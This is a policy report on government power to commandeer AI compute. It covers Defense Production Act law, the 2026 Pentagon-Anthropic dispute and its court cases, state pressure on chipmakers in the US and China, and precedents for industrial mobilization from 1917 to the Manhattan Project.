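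On Jackson's scale, a rated order for cloud time has strong legal authority because Congress has authorized such orders. An executive order seizing data centers would have much weaker authority. The companies could point out that Congress repealed a requisition power it had once given presidents. The government could answer that Congress repealed the power without forbidding its use, which would put the seizure in Jackson's uncertain middle category.

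Some narrower seizure powers survive outside the DPA. An editorial note in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code points to industrial mobilization provisions elsewhere in the code. In wartime, or when war is imminent, these let the president take over a plant that can make arms or military supplies if the owner refuses government orders. The Selective Service Act of 1948 has a similar clause that does not require a war but covers only articles or materials that Congress has authorized for military or atomic use. Both laws were written with factories in mind, so their wording might fit a chip plant but fits a data center poorly. Neither would let the president seize a facility whose owner obeyed every order.

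### Paying for what the state takes

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. This rules out Ackerman's proposal that the owners should get nothing. Courts usually award market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. But they have refused to include price increases caused by the government's wartime demand. The government can also pay after the taking, so a dispute over money would not normally stop a seizure.

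The closest precedent for temporarily seizing a data center may be *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). During the Second World War, the army took over a laundry in Omaha to wash uniforms, and the company, which had no other plant, lost its customers. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the company rent and also compensation for the lost value of its customer routes. If the government took a cluster of 100,000 chips for six months at an illustrative rent of $3 per chip-hour, it would owe about $1.3 billion in rent. A cloud company might also claim compensation for the customers it had lost to competitors.

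Those customers would have a much weaker claim. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's whole output for the year, and a buyer with a favorable contract for some of the steel sued for its loss. The Court ruled in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it, and owed the buyer nothing. An AI startup that lost its training slot to a government order would be in a similar position.

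Model weights are harder to price than machines. The Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so a developer could demand compensation if the government took its weights. But frontier weights are rarely sold openly, and their value depends on future profits.

### Existing products and new products

Rozenshtein wrote his analysis in February 2026, after the defense secretary threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic. His conclusions depend on whether the government is asking for something a company already sells or something new. By default, the regulations let a company refuse a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", though the Commerce Department can direct otherwise.

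Agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency have taken the view that the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets them make companies accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. Baker replies that Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly, and did not. The major questions doctrine strengthens his objection, because it requires clear words from Congress before courts read a vast power into a statute. The Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs. The DPA plainly authorizes some compulsion, so the doctrine would not defeat every order. But Rozenshtein thinks an order becomes harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority access to an existing product.

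Rozenshtein applies this to two possible demands. One is that Anthropic supply its model, Claude, without the contract terms that restrict military use. The government would argue that this is the same product because the weights stay the same. Anthropic would argue that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein finds both arguments plausible but thinks the government's case is slightly stronger because the allocation power lets the president set conditions.

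The other demand, that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety restrictions, looks much more like a demand for a new product. The government does have one textual argument, because the DPA's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a federal magistrate judge in New York refused one such request. The FBI relied on a general statute about court orders, so the government would have a stronger basis under the DPA, but judges might still be reluctant to make a company build something it objects to. Forced retraining could also violate the First Amendment if training decisions are editorial choices, since the company would have to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court has protected some choices that platforms make with algorithms, but it has not settled the question for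 AI models.

The same distinction helps with compute:

| Demand | Likely legal basis | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver chips to the government first | Priority order | Little, for products already on sale |
| Rent out a cluster that the company already rents to others | Priority order | Little, apart from delays for other tenants |
| Hand over a cluster that the company uses only for its own models | Allocation of facilities | The company sells no such service, and the order may amount to a taking |
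| Train a new model to government specifications | Compelled contract | Probably a new product, perhaps also a free-speech claim |
| Transfer ownership of the data center | None in the DPA | Congress repealed the requisition power |

A company that owns its cluster and rents out none of it could therefore resist commandeering more easily than a cloud company, at least in theory. If several developers moved their training into such clusters, a president would have to rely more on the barely tested allocation power.

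### A law that keeps expiring

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done at least 53 times. Those provisions lapsed in October 2025, and a government funding law that President Trump signed on November 12 restored them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). That law extended them to January 30, 2026, and the annual defense bill then extended them to September 30. A one-sentence section of another stopgap funding law moved the date to December 11, 2026, according to the text in the Congressional Record (2026). Trump signed that law on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

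By December 7, Congress had not agreed on what would come next. The House had voted 216 to 212 in July for a defense bill that would renew the DPA through 2031, but Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). The Senate was preparing a large year-end package that might include a defense bill (Rosenberg, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*, 2026), but House leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. If the DPA lapses again, the president loses the priority and allocation powers. The sections on voluntary agreements and protection from damages have no expiry date, so companies could still pool compute voluntarily.

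The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 7688, would renew the act for five years and narrow Title I in several ways. A House committee voted 41 to 0 for the bill in April. The president could act only when it is "necessary" for national defense, not merely "appropriate". To control the civilian market, the president would need a declared emergency or disaster as well as the two findings, and the controls could last no longer than a year, with one extension of up to 180 days. The Congressional Research Service again reads the emergency requirement as covering all priority orders, but the bill adds it only to the subsection on the civilian market. The bill would also bar the government from using Title III to raise its stake in a company to 15 percent or more.

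Other parts of the bill would strengthen the government's position. Fines for disobeying an order would rise to $100,000. Lawsuits against DPA actions would go only to the federal appeals court in Washington, so companies couldn't choose a friendlier court. Officials could also waive regulations to speed up purchases of critical technologies, a category that probably includes advanced AI chips. They might use this power to suspend the rule that lets companies refuse orders for things they do not supply. On balance, the bill would make it harder to ration chips nationally but perhaps easier to pressure a single company.

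### China, Taiwan and the Netherlands

China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 goes further than the DPA. Once the state has formally ordered mobilization, it may requisition civilian resources when its reserves fall short, and every organization and individual must comply. The state must return what it borrowed and pay for losses. But Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party, so a company could hardly expect to win an injunction against the leadership.

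Taiwan could use its All-Out Defense Mobilization Readiness Act of 2001. In peacetime, officials plan for mobilization and survey private resources and production capacity. In a war or similar crisis, the president can order full mobilization by emergency decree. The cabinet must approve the decree, and it lapses unless the legislature ratifies it within ten days. The government could therefore quickly take direction of the companies that own the world's most advanced fabs, although probably while the island was under attack.

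The Dutch Goods Availability Act of 1952 lets a minister give companies binding orders to keep essential goods available in an emergency. The government first used it in 2025, against the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia. ASML also falls under Dutch law, so the government could try to use the act to control its deliveries of lithography machines or spare parts. The Netherlands also has a general requisition law from 1962, whereas Congress let the comparable power in the DPA expire.

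### Courts and companies in an emergency

Statutes and precedents are a poor guide to how judges will behave in a crisis. The Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing steel mills during a war, but the war was undeclared and unpopular, and the immediate threat was a strike at home. Eight years earlier, in *Korematsu*, the Court had upheld a military order excluding Japanese Americans from the West Coast, largely because it deferred to the military. Judges who believed that China was months from superintelligence might behave more like the Court of 1944. Justice Jackson, concurring in the Truman case, expected that when Congress had neither granted nor denied the president a power, the outcome would depend more on "the imperatives of events" than on legal theory.

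How companies would respond is even harder to predict from the law. Rozenshtein expects that a company facing a DPA order would comply under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which can sometimes happen within days. But most pressure may never reach a judge. Baker observes that the possibility of an order can be enough for officials to get what they want through "consultation". A cloud company with large defense contracts might hand over a cluster after a phone call, leaving no order for a court to review.

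Timing also favors the government. The Supreme Court decided the steel case very quickly by its standards, but the mills still stayed under government control for 55 days because higher courts put the first ruling against Truman on hold while they considered the case. A frontier training run can finish in that time. A court could then return the data center to its owner but would have trouble making sure the government had kept no copy of the weights.

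## How governments have pressed AI and chip companies since 2025

Since 2025 the US government has demanded looser terms of use from an AI developer, bought a tenth of a chipmaker and helped a chief executive get his job back. It issued no DPA order in any of these cases. China's government has told companies which chips to buy and told some researchers not to travel. Neither government seized compute in these cases, so they are evidence of how officials apply pressure and how companies respond, but not of whether a seized data center would keep working. There are only a few cases, and the American ones all happened under one president.

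### The ultimatum to Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov, with looser terms of use than the commercial version. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Only the contract enforced these limits, because Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or block particular uses. The Pentagon accepted the limits when it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats these facts as undisputed.

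That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do with data about Americans. The Pentagon denied wanting either use, so the two sides were mainly arguing about who sets the limits. The Pentagon's spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, pointed out that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal.

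Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on February 24, 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and the Pentagon's partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to force the company to comply. The second threat treated Anthropic as essential, even though the first treated it as a danger to national security.

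Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation a little over an hour later.

The government had threatened to compel the company with a DPA order but instead punished it with the designation. The order would have aimed to get the Pentagon an unrestricted Claude, though probably after a court fight over the act's scope. The designation did not get the Pentagon any model.

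### A ban that could have cut off compute

Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Amazon and Google, which provide Anthropic's cloud computing, are major Pentagon contractors. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that a literal reading of the ban would have cut Anthropic off from the compute it needs to operate. They compared the government's approach to the start of a partial nationalization, in which the government takes the technology if it can and otherwise destroys the company.

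That comparison goes a little far, since the government gained no shares, managers or chips. But of the American cases, this one came closest to taking compute away from a frontier developer. It also shows a weakness of renting compute, because a government that can't easily seize a developer's clusters may be able to frighten the companies that own them.

The ban had little basis in law. One of the two statutes behind the designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems but does not regulate contractors' private business. Congress passed a law to impose similar restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei. The only earlier publicly reported use of either statute was against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties. The formal letter that Anthropic received on March 4 was narrower than Hegseth's announcement and covered only purchases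 for national security systems.

By then many agencies had cut Anthropic off, some within hours. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the ban, and Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

Other parts of the government kept dealing with Anthropic. US forces reportedly used its technology in strikes on Iran hours after Trump's announcement. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael told Amodei in an email about a draft contract that they were "very close". In April the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability.

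The day after the ban, OpenAI announced a contract with the Pentagon for classified work and claimed three red lines much like Anthropic's. Endrias and Rozenshtein note that the published wording may amount to little more than "all lawful use", because it ties the limits to laws and policies that the government can change. If so, competition between developers weakened Anthropic's safety terms, since the Pentagon could replace a supplier that insisted on them. A single project would remove this competition, but it would also leave no outside supplier able to refuse the government.

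### Two courts, two answers

Because Hegseth had used two statutes, Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court, California | Suspends Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban and one designation |
| April 8 | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refuses to suspend the other designation |
| August 27 | Federal district court, California | Rules for Anthropic on nearly all claims |
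| September 25 | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upholds the other designation, 2 to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not do this, because a deployed model does not change by itself and the company cannot access the Pentagon's systems to modify it or shut it down.

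The appeals court in Washington applied a different statute, which covers attempts to manipulate a system to "deny" or "disrupt" its operation. The majority read "deny" as declining to allow something, with no hostile intent required. It considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive saboteurs. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk once it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, but Henderson's warning does seem to follow from the majority's definition.

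The Pentagon had a serious argument about reliability. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may turn down the government's business, but that a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. Endrias and Rozenshtein accept that such a vendor can be a single point of failure. That risk is a good reason to switch vendors, which Lin's rulings left the Pentagon free to do, but not to stop Amazon from renting servers to Anthropic.

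Lin's first order came 27 days after the bans, about half the time the steel companies waited in 1952. It suspended the most damaging part of the bans, the prohibition on doing business with contractors. But the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain the whole time, because the court in Washington left the second designation in force. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, that court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during the war with Iran.

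On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The full court had overturned rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The June memorandum

While the lawsuits continued, Trump extended the Pentagon's position to all national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, requires them to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system their personnel depend on, or materially change one without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions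 of up to a year.

It is unclear whether this rules out usage limits like Anthropic's. The text refers to a company's "capability" to prevent use, and Anthropic had no technical means to do so. But an agency could argue that a contract clause also prevents use. The appeals court later read the word "deny" in a similar way.

The memorandum is milder on compute. It gives officials 90 days to plan how national security agencies will get enough advanced computing, including new high-security AI facilities if Congress provides the money, and does not mention taking private capacity. It also directs agencies to help "willing" companies protect their most advanced AI, such as by vetting staff and guarding data centers. Aschenbrenner expected this kind of security to require something close to a government project. Under the memorandum, agencies would offer it to several private companies at once,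 though a voluntary program may not reach the companies with the weakest security.

Commentators disagreed about the direction of the policy. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the memorandum and an executive order issued a few days earlier. The privacy group EPIC's headline was *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Both readings have some support, because the memorandum requires testing and compliance with the law but makes commanders and agency heads responsible for both and reduces the supplier's say. Little may be lost if the agencies test carefully, but suppliers will find it harder to object if they don't.

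### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

In August 2025, President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Tan stayed, and later that month Intel agreed to give the US government a stake of about 10%, funded largely by grants the company had already been awarded but not yet paid. The same month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales of certain AI chips to China in exchange for export licenses.

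The *Washington Post* then reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed pressuring the board with the threat of the DPA. A Pentagon official replied that these conversations "never happened", according to *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026).

The DPA does not let a president choose a company's managers, as The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* points out. But an unnamed administration official told the *Post* that the government could use the act to shift Nvidia's production toward less profitable military projects. If the government threatened to do so, it would be using its power over deliveries as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

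Even if the conversations took place, there is no public evidence that anyone delivered the threat to the board. Vice President JD Vance spoke privately with Huang and helped get the directors an assurance that the administration did not consider him a security threat. Directors worried about espionage had good reason to want that assurance, which is a simpler explanation for Huang's return. Senators from both parties demanded to know which officials had given the board such advice and on what basis.

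### Stakes in Intel and perhaps in AI developers

The Intel deal also began with pressure on a chief executive. On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded that Lip-Bu Tan resign because of his investments in Chinese companies. Tan met Trump at the White House four days later, and on August 22 Intel announced that the government would take a 9.9 percent stake in the company. Trump later boasted that Tan came in wanting to keep his job and ended up giving the country $10 billion.

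The government paid $20.47 a share, about $4 below that day's closing price. Of the $8.9 billion, $5.7 billion came from grants that Intel had won under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to subsidize American chipmaking, but had not yet received. The rest came from a program for secure military chips. According to Intel's announcement, the government would be a passive owner with no board seat and would vote with the board on most matters. The government also got the right to buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share if Intel gave up majority control of its fabs. That right makes selling the fabs more expensive for Intel's other shareholders, but it does not entitle the government to any chips.

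In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give nine companies $2 billion for quantum computing in exchange for smaller equity stakes, including a reported 1 percent of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026).

The proposed stakes in AI developers had a different origin. White House officials had reportedly been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year when Trump confirmed on June 5, 2026, that officials were discussing a plan to make the public "a partner" in the companies. OpenAI would donate shares to a fund, which might pay dividends to households. The company had published its own proposal for a public wealth fund in April. The size of the stakes was still undecided in June.

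As far as public reports show, OpenAI was not resisting. A developer might offer shares to win public support or to head off Sanders's demand for 50 percent. It might also hope that a government with a financial interest would treat it leniently, which is the favoritism Thierer worries about. None of the plans reported in June would have given officials control over training runs or safety tests.

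### China directs the chips and watches the staff

Chinese officials intervene more directly in compute, but they publish few of their instructions, and most accounts come from journalists with unnamed sources.

Several of the reported instructions concern which chips companies may buy. In September 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Some had planned to buy tens of thousands. In November, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centers could use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips, mainly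 for three large internet companies, which comes close to the state allocating chips itself.

These instructions may have left Chinese developers with less useful compute, at least for a while. According to the *Financial Times*, officials encouraged DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, to train its next model on Huawei chips. The training runs kept failing even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the model. The government was apparently willing to slow one of China's best developers to reduce the country's dependence on American suppliers, so a state that controls compute will not necessarily use it to build the strongest model as fast as possible.

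China also plans where computing centers go. Its Eastern Data, Western Computing program, launched in 2022, set up eight national hubs to move work from the crowded coast to inland regions with cheaper power. Local governments and state companies built many centers, but demand fell short of supply. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many were using only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity, and that officials were planning a national network to sell the surplus. This resembles pooling, but renting spare capacity from many centers is far easier than running one large training job across them.

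Chinese officials have also restricted travel by people who work on AI. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. According to The Information, some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Such limits make it harder for engineers to leave, and may make researchers less willing to join the affected companies or to discuss safety problems with foreign colleagues.

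### When pressure worked

Without a compulsory order, Intel reached a deal 15 days after Trump attacked its chief executive, and Nvidia's board reversed itself in 11 days. Intel was short of money and received billions, and Nvidia's directors received an assurance that the government was well placed to give. Anthropic refused and was punished. Pressure may work best when officials can also offer something, though three companies are too few to establish that. The public record also probably overrepresents open fights, because a company that gives in quietly has little reason to disclose it.

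Only the Anthropic dispute directly involved safety terms, and even there the Pentagon's demand concerned how it could use Claude. It did not ask Anthropic to test less or train a more dangerous model. The indirect effects could still be large. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In the California case, 38 people who work on AI told the court that the government's actions discouraged professional debate about the technology's risks. An engineer who thinks a model is too unreliable for a weapon now has to consider that saying so in public might cost the company billions.

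Officials in these cases mostly wanted things that a board or chief executive could grant with a signature, such as shares, contract terms or a reappointment. Commandeering a training run would require hundreds of skilled people to keep doing difficult work for an employer they had not chosen. DeepSeek's failed runs on Huawei chips show how hard that work can be even when the engineers cooperate.

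## The record of industrial mobilization from 1917 to the pandemic

American governments have redirected private industry many times since 1917, from taking over the country's railroads to placing rush orders for ventilators. In most cases, the same managers and workers kept running the plants. None of these cases involved compute, but they are the best evidence available on how long goods take to arrive after a government orders them, what other shortages result, and whether owners get their property back.

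### The railroads, 1917 to 1920

The nearest precedent for pooling compute is probably the federal takeover of the railroads, because it made competing companies' networks work as one. EBSCO's *The Railway Control Act* reports that by the end of 1917, coal for heating and for ships was stuck hundreds of miles from the coast. The government had caused part of the jam, because Army supply bureaus competed with one another and with the Navy for goods. A U.S. Army history says the resulting congestion almost paralyzed the war effort. The railroads had tried to coordinate voluntarily, but *Transportation*, a survey from the National Bureau of Economic Research, mentions serious doubt about whether antitrust law allowed this.

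President Wilson announced a takeover of the railroads on December 26, 1917, using a 1916 law that let him take control of transport systems in wartime. He put his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge. The government rented the railroads rather than taking ownership, paid the companies a standard return and suspended the laws against pooling, as Burns explains in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)*. McAdoo filled the regional posts with experienced railroad managers and told them to set aside their loyalty to their own companies, according to Financial History (2024).

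McAdoo's administration soon began sending freight by the most efficient route, regardless of who owned the track, and the jam eased by the spring of 1918, partly because the weather improved. New equipment took longer. The first of the government's standard locomotives, which any company could use, left the factory in July, about half a year after the takeover and four months before the war ended.

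The bill was large. Time magazine reported an official estimate that expenses had exceeded receipts by $1.12 billion over 26 months. The government paid another $536 million to guarantee the companies' earnings for six months after it returned the railroads. The companies also claimed $768 million in damages because, they said, it had neglected maintenance. (A government that rented a data center would have the same temptation to run it hard and leave the repairs to the owner.)

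After the armistice, McAdoo proposed five more years of federal control of the railroads to give Congress time to consider reforms, according to Financial History. The unions wanted permanent nationalization. Congress instead returned the railroads to their owners on March 1, 1920, almost sixteen months after the fighting stopped.

### How priority ratings lost their meaning

In the Second World War, the US government began with priority ratings, a tool it still has. Officials rated military contracts A, B or C, with ten grades in each letter, and a factory had to fill an A-1 order before an A-2 order. Contractors could pass their ratings on to suppliers. The problem, according to *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996), was that officials tended to give every contract an A-1 because none of them wanted the blame for a late project, and contractors did the same with their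 subcontracts. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later it added AA and AAA above them.

The problem got much worse after Pearl Harbor. In January 1942 President Roosevelt created the War Production Board by executive order and gave its chairman, Donald Nelson, all the president's powers over factories, materials and priorities. Nelson left contracting to the Army, the Navy and other agencies. In six months they signed more than $100 billion of contracts, more than the whole economy had produced in its best year. *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history from 1946, describes a priority rating in this period as no more than a "hunting license" for materials.

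Suppose a factory makes 100,000 chips a month and fills orders with the same rating in the order they arrive.

1. At first, officials give the A-1 rating to orders for 20,000 chips. A new A-1 order waits about six days, and all other customers wait behind it.
2. Officials then give A-1 ratings to orders for 400,000 chips. The next A-1 order waits four months, however urgent it is. The rating still puts these orders ahead of civilian ones, but it no longer separates a vital order from a trivial one.
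3. Officials create a higher grade, A-1-a, for one urgent order of 10,000 chips, and the factory fills it in three days.
4. Other buyers notice and get 90 percent of the old A-1 orders upgraded. Now 360,000 chips are in the new grade, and the next urgent order waits more than three and a half months.

An even higher grade would fail in the same way, because the orders exceed what the factory can make. This is a problem for the US-China commission's proposal to give the whole "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the Pentagon's highest. The rating would move AI chips ahead of chips for other uses, but a chipmaker would still not know which of two DX-rated AI projects mattered more.

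### Rationing instead of ranking

Nelson's first replacement for the ratings was a plan to ration a long list of materials to thousands of plants individually. The Army and some large manufacturers considered it unworkable. In November 1942 his deputy Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker, announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which covered only steel, copper and aluminum:

1. Each claimant agency, such as the Army or the Navy, told the Board how much metal it needed.
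2. The Board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. The agency divided its allotment among its main contractors, using numbers that worked like ration tickets.
4. Contractors passed the tickets to their suppliers until they reached a mill, which had to honor them.

Unlike a rating, an allotment had a quantity limit and an expiration date. In the chip example, the Board would issue allotments for about 100,000 chips a month, and an agency that wanted more for one program would have to cut another. Agencies still exaggerated their needs. For the last quarter of 1943, they requested 27.5 percent more carbon steel than the Board expected the mills to produce, and the Board granted about 85 percent of the request.

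Private managers kept running the plants under the Controlled Materials Plan, which ended with the war. But the plan became compulsory only in July 1943, eight months after it was announced, and the papers of its designer, Ferdinand Eberstadt, suggest that he had great trouble finding qualified staff. A government that wanted to ration compute would need people who understood clusters and training runs, and most of them work for the companies whose compute it would ration.

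The plan also did not address some shortages. Valves, motors and other components were still allocated by priority ratings. According to *Full Tide of War*, another part of the official history, a manufacturer with too many AA-1 orders had to fill them in the order they arrived, so the Navy might get electrical equipment for ships a year away from launch while the Army waited for something it needed urgently. By 1944, propulsion machinery and skilled labor limited shipbuilding more than steel did. If officials rationed AI chips successfully, the shortage could likewise shift to memory, power transformers or engineers.

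### Car factories and the slow start at Willow Run

The Board stopped the production of civilian cars in February 1942. How quickly a car plant could then supply the military depended on how much its product had to change. The Army could take trucks straight from civilian production lines. Landon-Lane and Rockoff find that output of most other munitions began to grow much faster in January 1942, right after Pearl Harbor, but find no such break for vehicles. They suggest this is because manufacturers could make trucks without waiting for new or converted factories.

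In the spring of 1941 Ford broke ground at Willow Run, near Detroit, on a government-financed plant to build B-24 bombers the way it built cars. The plant did not complete its first bomber until the fall of 1942 and had made only 56 by the end of that year. Critics nicknamed it "Will It Run?" Ford had to make thousands of special tools because another company had designed the aircraft for slower production methods. The Army Air Forces kept changing the design, and many workers could not find housing nearby. Ford was one of the world's most experienced mass producers, yet it took roughly three years to reach a rate of about one bomber an hour, in 1944. After the war, a new carmaker, Kaiser-Frazer, took over the plant.

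Conversion also caused problems that nobody had planned for. Locomotive plants switched to making tanks when the country needed locomotives more, and truck plants switched to aircraft parts, which later led to a truck shortage. The official history attributes these problems to the scramble for contracts, in which each agency knew only its own needs. A state that moved every large cluster onto one training run could make the same mistake, for example by leaving too little compute for safety research or cyber defense.

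### Government plants with private operators

Willow Run was one of many plants that the government paid for and private companies ran. In August 1940 the Roosevelt administration set up the Defense Plant Corporation to finance such plants and lease them to manufacturers. Duncan (2017) notes in a review of Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation* that this arrangement became increasingly important. Companies liked it because the government would be left with any factory nobody needed after the war.

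Critics had blamed Alcoa, then the dominant aluminum producer, for expanding too slowly in the late 1930s. Once the Defense Plant Corporation offered contracts with good profits and little risk, Alcoa built new plants, and production tripled between 1941 and 1943 without any need for seizure. Afterward the government broke up Alcoa's near-monopoly by selling aluminum plants it owned to two newer competitors, Reynolds and Kaiser.

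The Board's planners warned in March, May and June of 1942 that agencies were starting more factories than the country could use. Many of the new plants never got enough workers or raw materials, though building them had used up scarce steel and copper.

### Seizures of mines, railroads and a mail-order company

During the Second World War the government seized companies in labor disputes more than four dozen times (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020, *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*). The targets included coal mines, the railroads and an aircraft plant. The government seized some companies to end strikes over pay and others because the owners would not follow union rules, so the Trotskyist writer Art Preis (1945) was only partly right to consider the seizures strikebreaking. In at least one order, Roosevelt told the secretary of war to run the plants on the employment terms already in force.

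The Montgomery Ward case was the most controversial. The mail-order company had 78,000 employees and 30 million customers. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, defied a National War Labor Board order to renew a union contract, and workers in Chicago went on strike in April 1944. Roosevelt then told his commerce secretary to seize the company's Chicago facilities. He relied on a 1943 law that allowed the seizure of plants useful to the war effort, and on his general powers as president. Two soldiers carried Avery, who was almost 70, out of the building.

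Avery went on managing most of the company's business by telephone. About 60 percent of Americans polled called the seizure a mistake, and the government gave up control in less than two weeks. After another strike in December, the government seized the company's operations in nine cities and kept them until October 1945. A trial court ruled against the second seizure, but an appeals court reversed that ruling. The government returned the properties just before its response was due in the Supreme Court, so the justices never decided the case.

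When Montgomery Ward claimed that its business had nothing to do with the war, the attorney general pointed out that the company had described itself as essential to the war when it wanted scarce materials, and had received tens of thousands of priority ratings. An AI developer that calls its models vital to national security when it wants chips or power permits would give future officials the same argument.

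The government made a few seizures to increase output. In April 1942 the Navy took over Brewster Aeronautical, which was delivering too few planes, and installed new private managers within weeks. Production eventually improved, but the company remained troubled, and the Navy canceled its fighter contract in 1944.

### The Manhattan Project's money and schedule

The Manhattan Project, the usual model for a state AI project, was more a rush to build a new industry than a seizure of an existing one. Roosevelt approved it, and from the summer of 1942 the Army ran it through contracts with private companies. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. Other companies ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge.

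The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, or about $30 billion in 2019 dollars, according to Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. Most of the money went to engineering problems such as separating uranium and making plutonium. The project cost about 0.4 percent of GDP a year, which Chessen and Martell (2025) equate to $100 billion a year today in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*.

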